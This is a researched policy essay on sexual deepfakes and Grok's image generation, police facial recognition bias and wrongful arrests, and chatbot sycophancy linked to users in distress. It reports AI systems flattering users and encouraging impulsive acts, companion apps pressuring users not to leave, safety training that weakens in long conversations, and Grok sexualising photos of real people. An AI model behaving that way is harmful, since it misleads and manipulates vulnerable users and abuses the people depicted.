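Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm it helps to cause. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 largely blocked such lawsuits against online services. It bars courts from treating a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided.

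If a site ignores a victim's requests to delete a deepfake that a user uploaded, she can sue the uploader if she can identify them. If she sues the site for defamation or invasion of privacy, a judge will normally dismiss the case because her claim treats the site as the publisher of another person's material. A newspaper that printed the same picture would not have this defence.

Congress had a sensible reason for this. In 1995, a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Services that moderated posts therefore ran a greater legal risk than those that did nothing. Section 230 removed that risk, and a companion provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Without such protection, few sites could risk hosting millions of strangers' comments and reviews.

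Section 230 doesn't cover federal crimes, intellectual property claims or, since 2018, certain claims about sex trafficking. It also covers only information that someone else provided. A company whose chatbot generates an image has helped to create it, so the company probably can't rely on Section 230, though this question is still fairly new to the courts.

Section 230 never stopped a platform from deleting a deepfake. It made leaving one up cheap.

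### The Take It Down Act

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, making it a federal crime to knowingly publish real or synthetic intimate images of someone without their consent. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, say the signing followed a resounding show of bipartisan cooperation.

Platforms got an extra year to prepare, and since 19 May 2026 they have had to remove such an image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request. As Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains, the duty applies broadly to websites, apps and services where users post content. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces it and can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

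The Act works around Section 230 by creating a new federal duty for platforms. Victims cannot sue a platform under the Act, so they depend on the FTC being willing to enforce it. The duty begins only after somebody finds the image and reports it, by which time classmates may have seen it. The Act also doesn't cover the tools used to make the images.

The day after the deadline, the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America reported. It had also opened a complaints site. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still explaining how to use the site. None of this shows yet whether platforms are removing images faster.

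### Free speech and overblocking

Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the removal duty while agreeing that the abuse is real. They mainly worry that platforms will delete lawful material. A moderator with 48 hours often can't establish who is in a picture or whether she consented. The platform risks a penalty if it wrongly leaves the image up, but the Act protects it from liability for wrongly removing the image in good faith. The safe choice is therefore to delete nearly everything reported, including news photographs, satire and consensual pornography.

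The FTC's approach to enforcement strengthens this worry. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down*, one consumer complaint is enough to establish a breach if it shows that someone submitted a valid request and the platform left the image up. People could also abuse the takedown process to silence critics. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself too, because he said nobody was treated worse online.

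Supporters reply that most of the harm comes from delay, since an image can spread through a school in an afternoon. They add that US platforms have run a notice-and-removal system for copyright since 1998, and that the Act covers a much narrower class of material than that system does. Losing a lawful post for a few days is generally less harmful than having a fake nude of yourself stay online.

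That seems right for most cases, but it doesn't justify the Take It Down Act's omission of two safeguards found in copyright law. Copyright law lets the person who posted the material contest a removal, and makes people who knowingly file false claims liable for damages. Adding these safeguards to the Act would put little burden on genuine victims.

Another dispute is over bans on the tools. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for xAI or nudify apps but thinks the law is so broad that xAI is right. The First Amendment does allow some regulation in this area, and the supreme courts of Illinois, Vermont and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent. Laws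 against fakes are somewhat harder to defend because fakes reveal no private fact, and bans on software are harder still because the software may have lawful uses.

### Grok

xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which is built into Musk's social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that they could post a photo of a real person and have Grok undress or sexualise her in public. They did so on an enormous scale, and some of the photos were of children.

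Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, gives the number of child sexual abuse images as at least 23,000. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample of Grok's images, so it is an estimate and "at least" is too strong. Even if the true number was a fraction of that, this failure differed from the earlier ones because a large company's own product was making the images and posting them to a mass audience.

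X first responded publicly by putting the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Within about two weeks, X announced measures to stop such edits. The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, called this a "welcome development" but kept its investigation open, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

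Reuters found that, despite the restrictions, Grok still produced sexualised images even when users told it that the people shown had not consented (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found explicit material still on the service.

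Vergnolle's account suggests that xAI had invested little in prevention. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents, while the chatbot had 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year, according to an outside estimate. EU law already required X to assess the risks its services create. X had filed three annual reports, but none assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

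xAI controlled the model, the servers and the edit button, so it is fairly easy to judge what acting would have involved. It could have switched off edits of real people's photos in an afternoon, though it would have lost a popular feature. Section 230 and freely copied software don't easily explain its decision to leave them on.

### Regulators and courts in Britain and Europe

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. By 14 October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) had narrowed to X's duties on illegal content and had not yet reached a provisional finding.

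The case also exposed a gap in Britain's Online Safety Act, which covers material that users share with one another or find through search. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it therefore couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app, where a user deals only with the chatbot. Since 6 February, a different law has made it an offence to create or request such images, but that law applies to the individual who does so. Digital Watch reports that the government has since said it will bring chatbots within the rules and legislate against nudification tools.

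In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to bar one undressing service from processing Italians' data, as MLex (2025) reported. In March 2026, a Dutch court ruled that Grok must be disabled in the Netherlands, according to Dutch News' *EU parliament calls for ban on AI nudity-generating apps* (2026).

The European Commission opened its own investigation of X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which governs large platforms. Meanwhile, legislators added a ban to the EU's AI Act. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), companies may not sell AI systems in the EU whose purpose is to make such images, or systems that lack reasonable safety measures to prevent people from making them. The safety requirement matters more for a product like Grok, which has many other uses. It also partly answers objections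 like Masnick's, because it lets a company offer image editing if it takes precautions.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban, since X was arguably breaking existing rules that nobody had enforced. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the ban, told Euronews (2026) that people had perceived a gap in the law. Both have a point, because the Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks already applied to X, but it covers only very large services and not the small websites that exist only to digitally undress people.

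### Whether the harm has fallen

The EU ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. That afternoon, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to be offline. The ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October, including more than six million from the EU.

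One day is too soon to judge a law, but slow enforcement was predictable. Months earlier, a national regulator had told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not fully settled how national authorities and its own AI Office would divide the work (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*). The Commission has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal questions about how they keep nudifiers from spreading. Pressure on these companies may achieve more than fining anonymous operators abroad, who can ignore the fines.

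There is still no good evidence that the new duties have reduced the abuse in any of these places, and barely any data that could show it. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) summarises the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which counts non-consensual imagery among the harms already happening but finds that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. Visits and downloads measure interest in the tools rather than the number of victims, many of whom never find out about the images.

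Some of this ignorance is avoidable. AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, used EU law to request public data on nudification tools from platforms. Apple and Google provided it, Meta was still negotiating, and X refused. At the end of 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including failing to give researchers access to public data. Repeated surveys of schoolchildren, monthly traffic to the same ten sites, and platforms' actual removal times would together give a decent first answer.

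### Why it took so long

Section 230, a popular explanation for the delay, applies only to the United States. Britain and the EU have no liability shield as broad, yet they were hardly quicker to regulate. Open opposition doesn't explain much either. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records that Parliament backed the package containing the ban by 569 votes to 45. The package also relaxed rules for business, so the vote doesn't measure support for the ban alone.

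The better explanation is that sexual deepfakes were nobody's priority. The victims, mostly women and girls, were scattered and had strong reasons to keep quiet, since complaining in public leads more people to look for the pictures. Each case looked like isolated misconduct by a boy or cruelty by an anonymous man. In Bazerman and Watkins's scheme, political neglect usually involves a small group that lobbies hard for delay. Such lobbying was hardly needed here because so few people with power lost anything by waiting.

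Lawmakers would probably have acted sooner if most victims had been men, but in this case we can't separate the effect of the victims' sex from that of their youth and lack of money. Early public alarm about deepfakes also focused on elections, even though nearly all the deepfake videos Deeptrace counted were pornographic.

Legislators had fair reasons to be cautious about sweeping bans. No law could recall software that thousands of people had already copied, and a hasty one could have seriously harmed lawful speech. Those reasons don't apply to easier measures, such as keeping nudify sites out of search results, which needed no new law.

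The speed of the EU's eventual response also counts against the idea that the problem was too difficult to regulate. When the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, more than six years after Cole's article, it required labels on deepfakes but did not ban nudification tools. After the Grok images appeared, it agreed on a ban in about four months and put it into force before the end of the year. The legal questions had barely changed since 2024, but millions of people had now watched the abuse happen.

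## Facial recognition: measured error rates and repeated wrongful arrests

Governments had to tackle sexual deepfakes largely through private companies. Police facial recognition should be easier to control, because public authorities buy the software and can test it, change its settings or stop using it. Government laboratories have also measured its errors. Yet American police have repeatedly arrested people the software misidentified, and British police reportedly returned to a setting they knew was biased.

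### How police search for a face

An officer starts with a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software turns the face into a set of numbers, compares it with every photo in a database, and gives each pair a similarity score. It returns the highest-scoring photos, called candidates. Police can also set a match threshold, and the software leaves out any photo that scores below it.

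Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people only once in 100,000 comparisons. A search of 10 million photographs involves 10 million comparisons, so it would still return about 100 wrong candidates. The officer would have about 101 faces to consider if the culprit is in the database, with only one of them right, and about 100 wrong faces if the culprit isn't.

A higher match threshold removes wrong candidates but also misses more of the right ones. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested this trade-off in the software that UK police forces use to search the Police National Database (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). It took photos of 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 police custody photos.

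| Match threshold | Person in the database: search misses them | Person not in the database: search returns somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

The system is probably less accurate in real use than these figures indicate. The volunteers' photos were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike much security footage. The real database holds about 19 million images, roughly 100 times as many as the test database, so a search at the same threshold has far more chances to find an innocent lookalike.

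### The warnings of 2018 and 2019

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately three commercial systems labeled faces as male or female, using 1,270 photos of politicians from three African and three European countries. No system mislabeled more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one mislabeled 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The results gave reason to worry about police searches, but they didn't measure the accuracy of those searches, because finding a person in a database is a different task from identifying their sex.

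In December 2019, the US standards agency, NIST, published tests of 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using about 18 million photos of more than 8 million people. Many algorithms produced far more false matches for some groups than for others, often ten times as many and sometimes a hundred times. Even CaraComp, a company that sells face matching, repeats this result in its blog post *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026). With American police photos, false matches were more common for Black, Asian and Native American people than for white people. But some of the algorithms showed hardly any difference between groups in database searches, so a careful buyer already had better options.

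Facial recognition has become much more accurate overall. In NIST's tests, the best software failed to find the right person in 4% of searches in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. By 2025, software from the Japanese supplier NEC had an error rate of about 0.07% in a test on photos of 12 million people. The test conditions changed, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable, and good results on posed photos don't guarantee good results on a blurred still.

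Some governments and companies acted quickly on the warnings. In May 2019, San Francisco barred its police from using facial recognition, and in June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or paused sales of it to American police. Other suppliers kept selling it, and most police forces could keep using it.

### From Detroit to Fargo

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. They held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched a poor-quality security image to his old driving-licence photo. The match report stated that it was only an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest. To confirm the lead, detectives showed a set of photos to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the shop's video, and she picked Williams.

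Detroit police made a similar mistake in February 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. This time the witness was the victim himself, but the police showed him the old photo of Woodruff that the software had selected.

New York's police say they never arrest anyone on a facial recognition match alone. In April 2025 they arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after the software listed him as a candidate and the victim chose his photo. According to The New York Times, Williams was about eight inches taller than the man she had described, and his phone's location data put him miles away. He spent more than two days in jail.

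Three months later, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. Other accounts report that she spent closer to four months in jail. According to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), the police deny wrongdoing.

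Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. He sued, alleging that the detective relied solely on a face match, although the department's policy treats matches only as leads. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a federal judge ruled in November that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects officials from such lawsuits. The ruling lets the case go ahead but doesn't settle what the detective did.

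CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen such arrests in recent years. The true number is probably higher, because police don't always tell defendants they used the software, and someone without an alibi or a determined lawyer may never find out.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too much, even when other evidence contradicts it. It helps explain how a detective could overlook an eight-inch difference in height.

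Experimental evidence suggests that an earlier judgment can sway people comparing faces even when it comes from another human. In a 2020 study by John Howard and colleagues, 343 volunteers rated how alike pairs of faces looked. When told that a pair had already been judged to be the same person or different people, they shifted their ratings towards that judgment. It made little difference whether the judgment supposedly came from a computer or a human. A second officer who knows what the first one decided is therefore a weaker check than one who doesn't.

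Face searches can also mislead an unbiased officer. The software searches millions of people for the one who most resembles the suspect. If the suspect isn't in the database, it may well find an innocent person who looks very much like them. A detective or witness who then says the two look alike, or picks that person from a line-up of six, adds little evidence, because the software selected the person for that resemblance.

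Useful confirmation has to come from something other than the face, such as phone records, bank records or stolen goods. Detroit accepted this in June 2024, more than four years after Williams's arrest, when it settled his lawsuit for $300,000. Its police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a match or on a line-up that directly follows one. That rule is much better than a warning printed on a match report, because it specifies which evidence isn't enough for an arrest.

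### Britain's threshold

British police knew about bias in their facial recognition system well before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) reports that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false matches for women than for men. It also describes what happened after the National Physical Laboratory tested the system again.

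In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces then complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. According to its documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

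Official documents confirm much of this story. The laboratory's published results from October 2025 show that, at a threshold of 0.80, the share of searches that returned false matches was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women, the rate was 9.9%, about 100 times that for white women. The exact ratio is uncertain because the study included only 60 Black women and the rate for white women was close to zero, but chance can't plausibly explain the overall gap between white people and the other two groups.

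Neither the Home Office nor the police chiefs would tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold was in use. The official *Summary* (2025) of the tests states that, at the setting police used, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. That fits a threshold of 0.80 or lower, since the software found the right person in only 97.4% of the laboratory's test searches at 0.85. The summary also reports that, at the setting police used, the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

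The summary leaves out the increase and its reversal, so that part depends on the leaked documents. It is more believable because, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches.

The forces had reason to complain, because a fall from 56% to 14% could include the loss of many real suspects, some of them violent. The loss was smaller in the laboratory, where raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 cut true matches only from 99.0% to 91.9%. On that evidence, most of the lost leads would have pointed to innocent people. But true matches from blurred footage get lower scores, so investigations probably lost more real suspects than the laboratory results imply. Police could measure the loss by running a few hundred solved cases at both settings. Without such a comparison,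 the number of leads is a poor measure of the system's value, because it includes wrong leads as well as right ones.

The Home Office replied that it took the findings seriously and had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. It also said that trained officers review every result before anyone acts. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, though nobody knows how many people police had questioned because of a wrong match. A group of elected police commissioners and their deputies wrote in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* (Preston, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) that the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design".

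The police could also have tried a simpler remedy, upgrading their software. They were using version 5.5 when the supplier was already selling version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The supplier says its upgrades have greatly reduced the bias. That claim needs independent evidence, which the government could have gathered by testing the newer version.

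### The police case

Facial recognition helps police catch dangerous people. In one case from the official guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a stranger tried to attack a woman who had just got off a bus. Police matched security footage to a custody photo taken 14 years earlier, which a detective might never have found by hand, and arrested the man within 48 hours. He is now serving a life sentence.

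Live facial recognition, where cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, has a good recent record in London. Parliament's research service, POST, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct and led to 962 arrests. A watchlist is far shorter than a national database, so the software has fewer chances to be wrong. The force also uses a strict match threshold. According to ID Tech, testers found that Black people were more likely to get false alerts from the same software at lower thresholds, but found no false alerts at a threshold of 0.64.

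The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, with 173 arrests and notes that crime there fell by 10.5%. Without figures from a comparable area that had no cameras, one can't tell how much of the fall the cameras caused. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reports that the police hadn't released the full evaluation.

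The fairest comparison is with what police would do without facial recognition. Mistakes by eyewitnesses contributed to most of the American convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. A dozen or so known wrongful arrests is also a small number compared with hundreds of thousands of searches. These are reasons to keep the technology, but they don't justify keeping a biased setting or arresting people on a match alone.

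Some campaigners would ban police use of face recognition. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) sets out the Electronic Frontier Foundation's view that the technology is too dangerous for police whether or not it is accurate. That objection is mostly about surveillance, so better software won't resolve it. The wrongful arrests are a narrower problem with an easier solution.

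### Who counts the mistakes

The main obstacle in Britain seems to be that the same institutions buy the system, benefit from it and decide how much error to accept. The Home Office provides the database and commissions the tests, while police chiefs set the threshold. Outsiders can't object to the test results until they see them. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026) shows that the Home Office received the laboratory's initial findings in March 2024. The data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it heard about the bias only in late November 2025.

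Meanwhile, use of the system was growing. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported that in April 2025, seven months after police chiefs learned of the bias, the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches.

Police count and publicise arrests, but they have much less reason to count mistakes. If a search leads officers to question an innocent person for an hour and let them go, the force may record only that the enquiry produced no result. In February 2026, a minister told Parliament that the Home Office had set no acceptable rate of misidentification for live facial recognition and had not assessed the case for a compensation scheme, according to Parallel Parliament.

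The people misidentified have little influence. In a database search, they are people whose photos police already hold, including many who were never charged. They are also disproportionately from minorities. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would wrongly appear as the top candidate at a threshold of 0.70, assuming that the people police search for have the same demographic mix as the people they arrest. Asian men made up about 7% of arrests in the figures it used, but 27% of the wrong top candidates. White men made up about 69% of arrests and 29% of the wrong top candidates.

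In the deepfake case, few powerful people lost anything by acting. Here, the people who chose a fairer setting immediately lost leads, while those who benefited were strangers who would never know that a computer had left them off a list. Misperception explains some of the arrests but not the reversal of the threshold, because the police chiefs had the test results.

Essex Police chose differently and paused its live facial recognition cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias problems, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

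### New rules in Britain and Europe

In November 2026, the British government announced plans for a facial recognition law, compulsory independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a police force from using the technology. These measures would remove much of the conflict of interest if Parliament passes them and the watchdog sees test results promptly. The Home Office had expected the replacement for the biased algorithm to be in use in 2026, but it will now be available to forces from 2027.

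The EU's AI Act classes police facial recognition searches of recorded footage as high-risk. Suppliers will have to check their data for bias and design their systems so that the people overseeing them can guard against automation bias. Two qualified people will normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national law can exempt the police from this rule. Police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position on the basis of a match alone.

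These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the legislative package that banned nudification tools also postponed them. They will now apply to systems such as police face searches from 2 December 2027, almost ten years after *Gender Shades* was published, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The EU's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2026.

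The European Commission argued that companies needed more time because the technical standards weren't ready. That is a fair reason to delay detailed requirements for testing and paperwork, but police don't need those standards to check, before making an arrest, where a suspect was at the time of the crime.

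## Chatbots and users in distress: warnings that met growth targets

British police chiefs judged their face-matching software partly by how many leads it produced, a number that included wrong leads as well as right ones. Chatbot companies make a similar mistake when they judge a product by how much people like it and how often they come back, because a lonely, deluded or suicidal person may like a chatbot that agrees with everything and come back to it every night.

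### An early warning from the 1960s

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed the problem long before there were chatbot products to regulate. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each typed sentence for a keyword and turned the sentence into a question or remark. If a user typed that she was unhappy, it might ask whether coming to see it would help.

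In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet asked him to leave the room soon after she began typing to it. He hadn't expected that brief use of a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He was also dismayed that some psychiatrists saw ELIZA as the start of automated therapy. One group had suggested that a computer could handle several hundred patients an hour.

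Weizenbaum's early warning was imprecise. He identified the mechanism, that people readily credit a machine with understanding them, but he didn't predict suicides, and it's hard to see what safety rule anyone could have written for chatbots in 1976. The first warnings specific enough to act on came in 2023.

### Three deaths

In March 2023, the newspaper La Libre reported that a Belgian man in his thirties had killed himself after six weeks of intense conversation about climate change with Eliza, a chatbot on an app called Chai. His widow believed he would still be alive without the chatbot.

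Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to invented personalities on Character.AI, an app started by two former Google engineers. He had also been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

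Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued its maker, OpenAI, in August. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement before safety. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

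Both accounts can be accurate. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which acknowledges that ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide but break its own rules many messages later.

### How approval becomes agreement

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It comes largely from how developers refine a model after its initial training. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating usually combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe, and whether people like it.

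The relative weight of those signals can determine which kind of answer is favored. In this invented example, a frank answer scores higher on the developer's main signal, while a flattering one scores higher on user approval.

| Answer | Main signal | User approval | Score if approval counts for 20% | Score if approval counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

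Giving more weight to users' approval in training is enough to make a chatbot flattering, even if nobody wants that. Developers also knew about the problem, since researchers at Anthropic had reported in October 2023 that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

Agreeable answers plausibly keep people talking, but there is less evidence for this step. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) describes a survey of almost 600 American users of AI friendship apps. Those who found their app more agreeable and more available also showed more signs of addiction, though a survey taken once can't show which came first.

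When Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School (2025) sent goodbye messages to six companion apps, more than a third of the replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt, to stop the user leaving. One app never did this, so the pressure seems to be a design choice.

OpenAI says that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. This is likely because the model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, and hundreds of messages in the same mood can outweigh what it learned from short training examples. The safeguards are therefore least reliable for the people who talk longest, who may include some of the most troubled users.

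### The April 2025 update

OpenAI has described one such failure in unusual detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

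Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's behaviour, and the results were generally good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and the users' response than to the testers' impressions, and released the update.

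By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The correction was very fast, but users had found within days what OpenAI's tests had missed, because none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Yet its staff had discussed the risk for some time, its published rules for the model discouraged the behaviour, and it was already researching emotional reliance.

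In Bazerman and Watkins's terms, OpenAI had recognised the problem but not prioritised it. A remedy was also feasible, because the company began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process straight after the withdrawal. It promised to let concerns about a model's personality block a release even when user tests look good.

Adam Raine died about two weeks before the update, so the episode doesn't explain his death. The version OpenAI restored was the one people had used earlier that month.

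### Growth as the measure of success

OpenAI denies that it aims to hold people's attention, and says it cares more about being helpful than about time spent. Flat monthly fees are a decent reason to believe this, because a subscriber who talks all night costs the company more in computing than one who asks a quick question and leaves.

However, a company that needs investors also cares about how many people come back. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the head of ChatGPT had told staff in October that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The report relied on employees who had seen the messages. Since early 2026, OpenAI has also shown ads to some users, which gives it a more direct reason to want long conversations.

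Users also add to the pressure. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less sycophantic GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected to losing the older model that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Some said they had lost a friend. Any company whose competitors offered a warmer chatbot would have found it hard to refuse them.

This is a harder obstacle than the ones that delayed action on deepfakes. A search engine loses almost nothing by demoting a nudification site, but a chatbot company that makes its product less agreeable may see its ratings and return visits fall. The company would normally use those same numbers to judge whether a change was an improvement. It can't ignore ratings, because a thumbs-down often means the answer was wrong, so it also needs a separate measure of whether users are better off.

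### What 1.2 million people a week means

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy puts weekly users at more than 800 million, which would make this about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people more than once.

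None of this shows that ChatGPT caused the distress. In US government surveys, about one adult in 20 reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year. Any service with 800 million users would include many such people even if it had no effect on them, and some probably turn to a chatbot because they are already distressed. To find out whether chatbots make distressed users worse, researchers would have to compare them with similar people who don't use chatbots.

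The count is also unreliable. OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of rare cases. Suppose 1,000 people in every million are at risk, and the detection system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag 900 people correctly and 999 by mistake, so more than half of those flagged would not be at risk.

Even half of 1.2 million would be 600,000 people a week for whom the quality of a reply could matter a great deal. If one in 1,000 of them got a dangerous answer, that would be 600 people.

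### Trials of benefit and harm

The best evidence that chatbots can help comes from a trial that Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published in 2025. They gave their therapy chatbot, Therabot, to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by an average of 51% among the Therabot users with depression, a much bigger improvement than in the waiting group. Part of that improvement may have come from simply receiving attention. More importantly, researchers had trained Therabot on therapeutic conversations and monitored its messages for safety, so the trial is weak evidence of how a general chatbot would affect people using it without such monitoring.

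Some evidence suggests that ordinary companion apps can also help. De Freitas and colleagues found in experiments that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, at least in the short term. In a survey of about 1,000 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These students chose to use the app and judged its effect themselves, but a regulator who wants to restrict such apps should take those 30 or so people seriously.

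The main study on the other side is by Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, who followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks. As Chalkidis and Søgaard summarise it, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, so the explanation may be that lonely people talk more.

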